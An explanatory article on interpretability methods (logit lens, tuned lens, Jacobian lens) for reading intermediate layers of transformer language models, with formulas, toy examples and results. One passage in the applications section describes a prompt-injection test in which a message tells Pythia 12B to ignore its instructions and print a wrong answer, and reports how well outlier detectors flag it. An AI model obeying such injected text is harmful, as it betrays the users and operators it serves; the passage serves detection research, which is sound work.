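# The logit lens and the tuned lens as first-look tools for transformer language models

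## How the logit lens reads a middle layer

The logit lens and the tuned lens are methods for looking inside a language model as it processes text. Each takes the vector of numbers from a middle layer and turns it into a ranked list of words. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use these lists for a quick first look because they take little computation to make and anyone can read them. The logit lens is the older method and uses only parts that the model already has.

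### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives every token in that vocabulary a probability of coming next. Almost all language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that work on one vector per token position. The model first looks up each token's vector in a table called the embedding matrix. Each layer then computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier positions, and the other part works on each position separately.

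Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the term residual stream for the running total of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far. Its value at one layer and one position is a hidden state.

To turn the last hidden state into a prediction, the model first normalises it, shifting and rescaling it to a standard mean and size. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, which is high when the token's vector points the same way as the hidden state. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total.

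Comparing two sets of probabilities takes one more tool, the KL divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the vocabulary it is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

In bits, this is the number of times $Q$'s probability for a token must be doubled to reach $P$'s, averaged over tokens drawn from $P$. It is zero when the two distributions agree. At 4 bits, $Q$ typically gives the tokens that $P$ favours about a sixteenth of the probability $P$ gives them.

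### The formula

Write $h_\ell$ for the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ for the update that the layer computes, so that $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$. Following the additions from layer $\ell$ to the end of the network gives the model's output in terms of the state in the middle:

$$\text{logits} = \text{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell' \geq \ell} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big] W_U$$

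The logit lens sets the whole sum to zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) state the method in this form in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Read literally, the result is the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing. After the last layer, there are no layers left to omit, so the lens has to reproduce the model's real output exactly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions that tell a model not to produce a given word, uses this match to check its code for every prompt.

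The logit lens shows what the model would predict if the later layers added nothing. That condition matters more in the middle of the network, because the later layers do add something. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) interprets the lens more carefully, as a measure of how close the residual stream has come to a state from which the answer can be read off directly. On this interpretation, a poor reading means that the state is far from that format, but the answer could still be present in another format.

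David Bau of Northeastern University includes an example in his course slides *Neural Mechanics Week 1* (2026), using the open model Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". At the final position, the lens gives "Miles" from layer 23 to layer 29, "horn" with low confidence at layer 30, and "trumpet" at layer 31, the last layer.

### GPT-2 under the lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. A commenter later pointed to a paper on BERT, an earlier transformer, that had used essentially the same method a few months before. nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers, hidden states 1600 numbers wide and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 uses the same matrix as the embedding at the start and, transposed, as the unembedding at the end. The vectors at both ends were therefore already known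 to make sense as words, and nostalgebraist wanted to see whether the vectors in between did too.

The main test text was a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. nostalgebraist plotted it as a grid, with the tokens along the bottom and the layers up the side, and coloured the grid in three ways.

The top-guess plot prints the highest-scoring token in each cell. After "GPT-3, an", some early layers give "enormous" or "massive", which are wrong but plausible. After "an aut", the lens first gives "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it first gives "million", but the model's final prediction is a comma. The actual next word is "billion".

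A layer's top guess doesn't show where other tokens rank, so the rank plot gives the rank of the model's final top token at each layer. In most cases, the list of likely tokens was much shorter by the middle layers, even where the leading candidates were still in the wrong order. The KL plot compares each layer's whole distribution with the final one, and the difference shrinks fairly smoothly after the first layer. Together, the plots show a progression from nonsense in some very early layers to shallow guesses with the right part of speech or register, and then to good guesses, though some tokens skip a stage.

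After a single layer, the state was already closer in KL divergence to the final output, 47 layers further on, than to the input. This surprised nostalgebraist, since one would expect early layers to resemble the input and late layers the output, with a gradual shift in between. nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-2 immediately converts its inputs into something like predictions and then refines those, rather than keeping the inputs around.

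One of the post's own examples is hard to reconcile with this. The prompt contains a sentence about people sometimes using "plasma" to mean a state of matter, followed by the start of another, "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 predicts the obvious next token, "plasma", but the word ranks very low in the lens's output until the last few layers. To copy a rare word, the network must have carried it in some form through the layers where the lens did not show it.

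A commenter, Gurkenglas, found a flaw in the argument from KL divergence. KL divergence is not a distance, because it changes when the two distributions are swapped and does not obey the triangle inequality, so a layer can be close to both the output and the input. Plots that compare layers only with the output cannot rule this out. nostalgebraist agreed and added plots measured against the input. These still showed a jump after the first layer, but it was far smaller, and input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands out of some 50,000. The first "plasma" was preserved strikingly well. nostalgebraist suggested that early layers might preserve rare tokens for later copying, but noted that "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract did not fit this explanation. The plots therefore support a weaker claim than the original one, which is that GPT-2's first layer lowers the input token's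 rank without erasing the token.

nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" because the method is only one way to extract information from hidden states, and expected those states to hold further information that scores over tokens cannot show. Later users have sometimes forgotten the post's caveat.

### Why it can work, and why it need not

The definition of a transformer doesn't guarantee sensible readings at middle layers, because training adjusts $W_U$ to suit only the last hidden state. nostalgebraist imagined a network that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates its vectors by some arbitrary angle. The vectors would keep all their information, but the lens would output nonsense.

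Two features of transformers make it unlikely that each layer uses its own coordinates. The first is the residual connection. A layer outputs $x + f(x)$, where $f$ is the learned part, so leaving the vector alone is easier than rotating it. To rotate it by a matrix $R$, the layer would have to learn $f(x) = Rx - x$, which subtracts the old vector and writes in a new one. The second is weight decay, a standard training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If we assume, as an idealisation, that a layer needs weights proportional to the change it makes, then a change of size 1 made in one layer adds 1 to the penalty, while the same change spread evenly over 48 layers adds $48 \times (1/48)^2$, or about 0.02. Training therefore favours many small steps in a common set of coordinates. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and nostalgebraist admitted that it did not explain the jump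 at the first layer.

A toy model with three tokens, hidden states of two numbers and no normalisation shows what happens when the coordinates do change. Its unembedding vectors are (2, 0) for "cat", (0, 2) for "dog" and (−1, −1) for "the". A layer rotates the hidden state (1, 0.2) by 90 degrees, to (−0.2, 1).

| Token | Logit for (1, 0.2) | Probability | Logit for (−0.2, 1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
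| cat | 2.0 | 0.80 | −0.4 | 0.08 |
| dog | 0.4 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 0.87 |
| the | −1.2 | 0.03 | −0.8 | 0.05 |

Turning the state changes the reading from "cat" to "dog", although turning it back recovers the original exactly, and a later layer built for turned states would work correctly with it. The wrong reading also has a higher probability than the right one had, so a high probability does not rule out this kind of error.

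The logit lens has trouble when some layers use different coordinates from the last one, but not when the whole network is rotated together. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Since $W_U$ would rotate too, the lens would give the same words. The lens can also miss information that layers pass to one another. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with wide residual streams, the embedding and unembedding mostly use a small fraction of the dimensions. Layers can use the rest to communicate, and information stored there barely affects the logits.

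A near-zero probability for a word in the early layers is therefore hard to interpret. In the 28-layer model studied in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the forbidden word has almost no probability through the first 22 layers, and the paper takes this to mean that the model has not yet settled on any token. That may be right, but the probability would also be near zero if the model already represented the word in a form that the unembedding matrix $W_U$ does not pick up. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), on how models choose between writing systems, is more cautious. It notes that training never fits intermediate states to $W_U$, and restricts its analysis to the last ten layers.

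### Models on which it fails

In May 2021 nostalgebraist published a notebook testing the logit lens on models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo, an open family from the research group EleutherAI. The lens worked reasonably well across the sizes of GPT-2 but was close to useless on GPT-Neo. In *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, a later discussion among interpretability researchers, one participant recalls that the lens returned extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last for the smaller GPT-Neo models, and that the results for the bigger ones were only a little better.

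Another participant in that thread found something odd in GPT-Neo's token embeddings. Their average length is 11.4 and the length of their mean is 11, so nearly all of each vector is a constant offset that every token shares. Subtracting the mean makes the embeddings look normal. This concerns the start of the network and does not by itself explain the failures in the middle layers, but it shows how a large component that carries no information about the text can dominate a vector.

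The notebook offered a repair, which keeps the last layer and skips only the ones between:

$$\text{LogitLens}^{ext}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)]\, W_U$$

where $F_L$ is the update of the last layer. If that layer does much of the work of converting the stream into output format, it makes sense to treat it as part of the decoder. The repair helps only in part. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues still got no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

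They also found that the lens fails in a different way on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half the layers, the lens's top token is often the *input* token, which the model has just read, rather than a plausible continuation. nostalgebraist had found in 2020 that GPT-2's layers almost never look like the input, but that observation does not carry over to transformers in general. The same kind of readout can be a guess about the next word in one model and a repeat of the current word in another, and the list of top tokens doesn't indicate which it is.

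The formulas above also assume a "pre-LN" transformer, which normalises a copy of the residual stream before each layer and leaves the stream itself unchanged. "Post-LN" models repeatedly normalise the stream itself, so it is no longer a simple sum of layer outputs. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which studies a post-LN chess-playing network, had to extend the lens to account for the extra normalisations. Most leading language models are pre-LN, so this limit affects few of them.

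### Bias

Even where the readings look sensible, they can be off in a systematic way. Belrose and colleagues define this as follows. Run the model over a large body of text. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, average the probability that the final layer gives it over all positions, and call the result $p(v)$. Do the same with the logit lens at layer $\ell$, and call that $q_\ell(v)$. The lens is unbiased at that layer if

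$$q_\ell(v) = p(v) \quad \text{for every } v$$

No real lens meets this exactly, so they measure the size of the bias as $D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\ell)$.

This test is lenient. It requires only that the lens not favour or neglect particular tokens overall, so a lens that ignored the hidden state and always returned the model's average output would pass perfectly. On GPT-Neo-2.7B the logit lens fails it badly, with a bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even with the last layer kept in. For comparison, Belrose and colleagues found a bias of 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of two Pythia models, one with 160 million parameters and one with 12 billion. The bias between a middle layer of GPT-Neo, seen through the lens, and its own final layer is several hundred times larger.

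People often describe the lens's readings as the model's changing beliefs. nostalgebraist wrote of what GPT "believes" after each step, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the sequence of readings as an "evolution of belief". Belrose and colleagues object, using probability theory, that the readings don't change as a rational agent's beliefs would. New evidence may move such an agent's beliefs either way, but the agent can't expect in advance that they will move in a particular direction, because then they should have moved already. Suppose "the" gets an average probability of 1% from the lens at layer 10 and 4% from the final layer. Anyone who knows this can predict, before seeing the text, that the probability of "the" will rise on average. They could repeatedly bet on "the" at odds based on layer 10's probabilities and expect to profit.

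A neural network need not be a rational agent at layer 10, but if it isn't, its readings there are not beliefs in the required sense. Either way, when a biased lens shows a token rising in the predictions from layer to layer, part of the rise may come from what the model has computed about this particular text, and part from an offset that would fade in the same way on any text. Separating the two requires averages over many prompts, which is the sort of data from which the tuned lens learns its correction.

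## How the tuned lens corrects the reading

The logit lens sets the contribution of all later layers to zero. The tuned lens replaces that zero with a small trained correction and keeps the rest of the method. Belrose and colleagues derive the correction in two steps.

### From zero to an affine map

Zero is a poor guess if the later layers add much the same vector on every text. The model may have come to rely on that vector as a constant offset, and a hidden state without it is then unlike anything $W_U$ normally receives. The first step adds a learned vector $b_\ell$ in its place:

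$$\text{LogitLens}^{debiased}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

This vector stands in for the average contribution of the later layers. Since it is the same for every text, it can correct for a constant bias towards some tokens, but not for changes in coordinates between layers.

Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of hidden states across the layers of Pythia 12B to see how much the states change with depth. These matrices record how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. Two dimensions appear at layer 4 with so much variance that they dominate the comparison. Transformers often have a few such outlier dimensions, spread unevenly over the layers, and relying on them can be enough to make the logit lens fail. Without these two dimensions, the matrices become gradually less similar as the distance between layers grows. The covariance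 also often changes sharply at the final layer, the only one that $W_U$ fits.

The second step therefore multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix $A_\ell$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The translator for layer $\ell$ is an affine map, which multiplies its input by a matrix $A_\ell$ and then adds a vector $b_\ell$. The software's documentation, FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens*, explains that the translator is needed because representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched" from layer to layer.

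The rotation in the earlier toy model turned (1, 0.2) into (−0.2, 1) and the reading from "cat" into "dog". A translator with no added vector and the opposite rotation as its matrix undoes this:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

"Cat" is back at 0.80. Adding the vector (1.2, −0.8) would also have restored this state, but it fails on others. For example, the state (0.2, 1) reads as "dog", and the layer rotates it to (−1, 0.2). The matrix returns it to (0.2, 1), but adding the vector moves it to (0.2, −0.6), where "dog" has the lowest score of the three tokens.

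A translator can only approximate what the skipped layers would have done. It applies one fixed map to one hidden state, while the layers apply nonlinear functions and bring in information from other positions.

### Training

Belrose and colleagues keep the language model fixed and train each translator to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x \big[ D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big) \big]$$

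where $p(\cdot \mid x)$ is the model's own final distribution on the text $x$. The obvious alternative target is the token that actually comes next. A translator trained on that could learn to extract information that the model has but never turns into a prediction, and its readings would then partly reflect the translator's own skill. After "model with 175" in the GPT-3 abstract, for instance, training on the text would reward the lens for "billion", while training on GPT-2's output rewards it for the comma that GPT-2 predicts.

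This target has its own drawback, because anything in the hidden state that helps predict the final output lowers the loss, whether or not the later layers use it. The target also encourages the lens to skip ahead to the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) found that the lens does this.

Each translator starts as the identity, with $A_\ell = I$ and $b_\ell = 0$, so training begins at the logit lens and moves away from it only where that helps. Training runs for 250 steps of $2^{18}$ tokens each, about 66 million tokens in total. Belrose and colleagues could train a full set of translators in under an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs, and they released trained lenses for the most common open models of the time. The result doesn't seem to depend much on the training details. *Predicting Where Steering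 Vectors Succeed* (2026) trained new lenses on 100 million tokens of different text with a different optimiser, and on Pythia the new lenses' layer-by-layer scores correlated with those of the released lens at 0.94 to 0.99.

Training takes little compute partly because the tuned lens reuses the model's unembedding matrix, $W_U$, instead of learning a new one for each layer. In the largest GPT-2, which has a width of 1600, each translator has 1600 × 1600 + 1600 parameters, or about 2.6 million. A new unembedding matrix for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would have about 80 million. Across all 48 layers, the translators have 123 million parameters, while new unembedding matrices would have 3.9 billion, more than twice as many as GPT-2 itself. Belrose and colleagues also found that new unembedding matrices needed considerably more training steps and larger batches, and often gave worse predictions.

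### How much it improves the readings

The 2023 measurements cover models of up to 20 billion parameters, including the GPT-Neo and BLOOM models on which the logit lens had failed. The main measure is perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that a predictor is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every comparison, and its results varied less between separately trained models. Its bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B was also much lower. Belrose and colleagues measured all this on text kept out of training, so memorisation can't explain the results. Some improvement was still to be expected, because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's output.

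A translator trained on one layer also works on others, and moving it to a nearby layer usually raises the loss only modestly. The increase is smaller when the two layers' covariance matrices are more similar (a rank correlation of −0.78). It also depends on the direction of the move because of the outlier dimensions. A translator moved from a layer with these dimensions to a layer without them does worse than one moved in the opposite direction.

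Transferring a lens from a base model to a fine-tuned version of it is more useful. Belrose and colleagues combined the translators trained on LLaMA 13B with the unembedding matrix of Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, and compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On general web text, the transferred lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than the lens trained on Vicuna. On assistant conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly. Someone tracking how a model changes during fine-tuning may therefore not need to train a new lens for every version.

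The 2023 paper predicted that the method would carry over to other kinds of data, but it did poorly in one test on images. *LatentLens* (2026) followed the recipe closely on language models that receive images as a series of vectors, and counted how many of the readings at image positions made sense. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points on one combination of language model and image encoder, and did worse on the other three. This may be because such models are usually not trained to predict the next token at image positions, so their output there would be a poor target for the lens.

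### Does the lens use what the model uses?

Suppose that one direction in the hidden state marks a text as a legal document, but the later layers don't use it because they compute the same information from the words. A tuned lens could improve its forecasts by using that direction to favour legal terms, even though the direction doesn't affect the model's prediction. Belrose and colleagues ran two tests to check whether tuned lenses do this.

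The first uses a method they call causal basis extraction. To ablate a direction $v$, they set the hidden state's component along $v$ to its average over the dataset. They prefer the average to zero because zero may itself be an abnormal value that disrupts the model. Writing $r(h, v)$ for the altered state, the influence of $v$ on a function $f$ is

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h \big[ D_{KL}\big(f(h) \,\|\, f(r(h, v))\big) \big]$$

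"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" searches for the hidden-state direction that most influences the tuned lens's output, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. It then ablates the same directions in the model's own hidden states and lets the remaining layers run.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but almost none on the model, as would be expected if the lens relied on features that the model does not use. However, even directions that barely affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model is sensitive to some information that the lens leaves out.

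A lens could pass this test and still mislead if the features it uses affect the model's output differently. For example, a direction that raises the probability of "dog" in the lens might raise that of "cat" in the model. The second test, stimulus-response alignment, checks for this on Pythia 160M. It takes the ten most influential directions at a layer and replaces the hidden state's components along them with those from another, randomly chosen text. The change in the lens's output is the stimulus, and the change in the model's output is the response. The test compares the two using the cosine similarity of their changes in log probability, weighted towards tokens to which the model assigns high probability. The similarity is 1 if both distributions move in the same direction and around 0 if their movements are unrelated, as one would expect if the lens relied on features that don't affect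 the model's output.

The alignment rose with depth, and at every layer of this very small model it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. The two tests make it unlikely that the tuned lens gets its accuracy mainly from features the model ignores, at least in models of this size. They don't show that an individual word in a readout plays a part in the computation.

### Applications

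Two of the first uses were based on an experiment with the logit lens. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models a classification task with up to 40 worked examples, all with wrong labels that followed a consistent pattern. They used the lens to measure accuracy at each layer. To correct for any constant bias toward one label, they compared each label's probability with its typical value over the dataset.

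In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were right or wrong. The two accuracies then diverged at a point called the critical layer. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with wrong ones. Removing every layer after 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy with wrong examples from 37% to 48%, while accuracy with correct examples fell only from 66% to 64%. With wrong examples, cutting GPT-2 XL after layer 30 gained only 2.7 points, and cutting GPT-NeoX-20B after layer 32 gained 0.9. The standard errors were about 1.5 points, so GPT-J is the clearest case.

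Halawi and colleagues used the lens to find which layers to search, then traced the cause by removing parts of those layers. Removing only the attention parts of the late layers worked nearly as well as removing the whole layers. They identified five attention heads (separate units within attention) that attend to earlier false labels and copy them. Removing these five heads cut the accuracy gap between right and wrong examples by an average of 39% over 14 datasets.

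The method did not work on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens fails. Using the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues found the same pattern in BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models. When the examples were wrong, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer.

This suggested that the way the readings change from layer to layer might reveal other abnormal inputs, such as prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker inserts into a model's input. Belrose and colleagues ran Pythia 12B on nine tasks, with and without an added message telling it to ignore its instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They recorded the probability of each answer at every layer and gave these probabilities to two standard outlier detectors fitted only on normal prompts. They compared the results with those of a simpler method, which measures how far the hidden state at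 one middle layer is from those of normal prompts. The scores below are AUROCs, the probability that a detector ranks an injected prompt as more abnormal than a normal one, so 0.5 is chance. The score for each lens comes from the better of its two detectors.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Distance at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
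| QQP | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| MC TACO | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens detects this attack almost perfectly on five of the nine tasks, but so does the distance measure, which matches or beats the lens on eight. Someone who only wanted to detect this attack would have little reason to train a lens.

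The tuned lens measured how hard an example is better than the logit lens did. A lens's prediction depth is the number of layers after which its top guess stops changing. Belrose and colleagues compared this with the point in training when Pythia 12B's answer to the same example became fixed. With the tuned lens, the two correlated positively on all 11 tasks reported, and more strongly than with the logit lens on eight. On QQP, a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

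In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the released lenses to four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens in English text made up over 75% of the top guesses, compared with 33% at the end. They conclude that the model begins with statistical guesses and refines them as it takes in context. But the lens itself could produce this pattern. In the early layers of the model that Gurnee and colleagues examined, the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came almost entirely from the added vector $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. If the lens had little other information to use, training this vector to match the output would make it favour common tokens whatever the model was doing. Gupta and colleagues ran checks on the lens and maintain that the guesses reflect information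 in the early layers.

Gupta and colleagues' evidence about the middle layers is stronger, because part of it doesn't use a lens. On multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens first shows the valid options (A, B, C and D) gathering at the top of the list, and only later shows the model settling on one. To test this, they took the hidden state from a question with the options "positive" and "negative" and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a question with the options A to D. The model still answered with a letter after a swap in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a later swap. The change came at about the layer where, according to the lens, the valid options had filled the top places.

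## What the readings reveal about the model's computation

Gupta and colleagues moved hidden states between questions because a readout alone could not show what the model was doing with the words in it. If a lens ranks "Spanish" near the top while a model processes a Spanish passage, this could support three claims. The weakest is that the concept is decodable: the hidden state contains enough information to recover it. A stronger claim is that the model will go on to say "Spanish". The third, which interests most users, is that the model is using the concept to work something out.

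Each claim needs its own evidence. A concept is decodable if it appears in readouts more often when it is relevant than when it isn't. To show that the model is heading for an output, researchers have to compare the readout with the model's eventual output. To show that the model uses a concept, they have to change the concept in the hidden state, run the remaining layers, and check whether the answer changes as expected. They also need controls, because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of Minerva-7B, changes along the tested direction corrected 11 answers, while changes along a random direction or an unrelated token's direction corrected none.

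*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that a concept can be decodable from a model's hidden states even when the model doesn't use it for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in an unnamed language, with four kinds of task. On a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts for every task. They then replaced it with "French" in the hidden states. When asked to name the language, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

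A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the readouts. When the model continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines at about the right column, so it must have kept track of their length, yet the readouts contained no numbers. Numbers did appear when the model was asked how many characters a line had. A word's absence from a readout is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

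A hidden state can also retain information that the model can no longer use. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied small looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, on tasks that require applying a list of operations in order. When an operation was due, replacing its hidden state with the one from two loops later, after the model had applied the operation, cut accuracy at that step to 9.4%. Adding back a single direction, which marks an operation as still to be done, restored accuracy to 93.8%, while adding a random direction of the same length had no effect.

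### The Jacobian lens

The readouts in the Spanish experiment came from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. Like the tuned lens, it multiplies the hidden state by a matrix before applying the logit lens. The matrix comes from derivatives of the model itself:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \geq t,\; \text{text}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right], \qquad \text{JLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

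The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final state at position $t'$ changes in response to a small change in each number in the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The average is over all positions $t$, all positions $t' \ge t$, and a thousand ordinary texts. Averaging over texts removes the effects of a concept that are specific to any one text and leaves its general tendency to make the model output certain words.

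If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the J-lens becomes the logit lens. Unlike the tuned lens, the J-lens has no added vector. Because the average includes later positions, its top words are ones that the state tends to make the model output now or later, not necessarily as the next token.

### A test with known intermediate concepts

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt: multi-step facts, associations, multilingual questions, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming poetry and misspelled words. They knew in advance which intermediate concept each prompt required, and that concept appeared in neither the prompt nor the model's next output. They chose one position per prompt and counted the concept as recovered if it was among the lens's top $k$ tokens there at any layer. The overall score combines the results for different values of $k$, and a lens that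 always ranked the concept first would score 1.

In one multi-step example, the model has to work out that the question is about the colour of Mars. The top readings, with depth as a percentage of the network, were:

| Depth | J-lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 38% to 58% | "color" | fragments such as "vah" | "red" |
| Above 58% | "Mars", then "red" | "Mars", then "red" | "red" |

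The tuned lens shows the answer early but doesn't show the steps clearly. "Mars" appears in its list at some layers, but below predictions of the output. Gurnee and colleagues picked this example to illustrate the difference, so the scores over many prompts are better evidence. The tuned lens came last, and the J-lens scored highest on all six kinds, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step facts and associations.

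The tuned lens recovered almost no intermediate concepts on the association and poetry prompts. On those prompts, the chosen position comes just before a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to predict the next token should rank punctuation first. The low scores show that the tuned lens is the wrong tool for finding intermediate concepts, but it was still the best of the three lenses at predicting the model's output at every depth. The J-lens was the worst at this through most of the network.

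None of the lenses gave meaningful readings in the first third of the network. The tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity there, so its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the added vector.

They also tested whether the model uses the directions that each lens assigns to its tokens. On the multi-step prompts, ablating the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as ablating the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. In a swap test, they exchanged the amounts of two concepts' directions in a hidden state and left the rest of the state unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, but after a swap of "spider" for "ant", it answered 6. Over 50 two-step questions, swaps along J-lens directions produced the intended new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and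 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps along the other two lenses' directions worked less often.

Such results still show half the effect, so the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far in concluding from them that the logit lens and tuned lens are largely useless for interventions. Gurnee and colleagues themselves call the logit lens very useful in practice and say it captures much of the same content in the later layers. They did not find that the tuned lens added anything to the other two.

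### Why a fitted map skips ahead

Fitting a map to the model's output differs from taking a derivative, as a small example shows. Suppose one number in the hidden state, $m$, is 1 when the text is about Mars and 0 otherwise. The residual stream carries $m$ to the end, where it raises the score for "Mars". A later layer also adds 1 to the score for "red" whenever $m$ is above 0.5.

A linear map fitted to the final state raises "red" by 1 whenever $m$ rises by 1. It outputs "red" even when applied before the later layer has run, when the model has not yet computed it. The derivative measures the effect of a tiny change. Moving $m$ from 1 to 1.01 raises "Mars" by 0.01 but leaves "red" alone, because $m$ was already past the threshold. The same holds near 0, so the derivative gives "Mars" but not "red". Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, gives the same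 explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited him to write. He says a tiny change is too small to set off the further computation that a fitted map would include.

This argument has a limit, which Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, make precise. Let $f$ be the smooth function that the remaining layers compute from a hidden state $h$. If the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), then

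$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\, \text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The left side is the average derivative, and the right side is the matrix of the least-squares linear fit to $f$. In the example, if $m$ followed a bell curve around 0.5, many states would lie near the threshold, where a small change switches "red" on. The average derivative would then include "red" exactly as much as the fit does.

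The J-lens's advantage therefore depends partly on hidden states not being Gaussian. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache mention in their part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that activity along the J-lens directions is far from Gaussian, with occasional large spikes. The theorem also treats the final state as a function of one hidden state, but attention makes it depend on hidden states at other positions too. A fit to one hidden state picks up the effects of anything at those positions that correlates with it, whereas a derivative holds those positions fixed.

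Another difference is that the J-lens covers later tokens, while the tuned lens covers only the next one. Nanda points out that versions of the J-lens limited to the current position beat the logit lens only slightly, so most of the J-lens's lead over the logit lens comes from later tokens. But the logit lens beat the tuned lens without covering later tokens, so the tuned lens's narrower target can't be the whole reason it came last.

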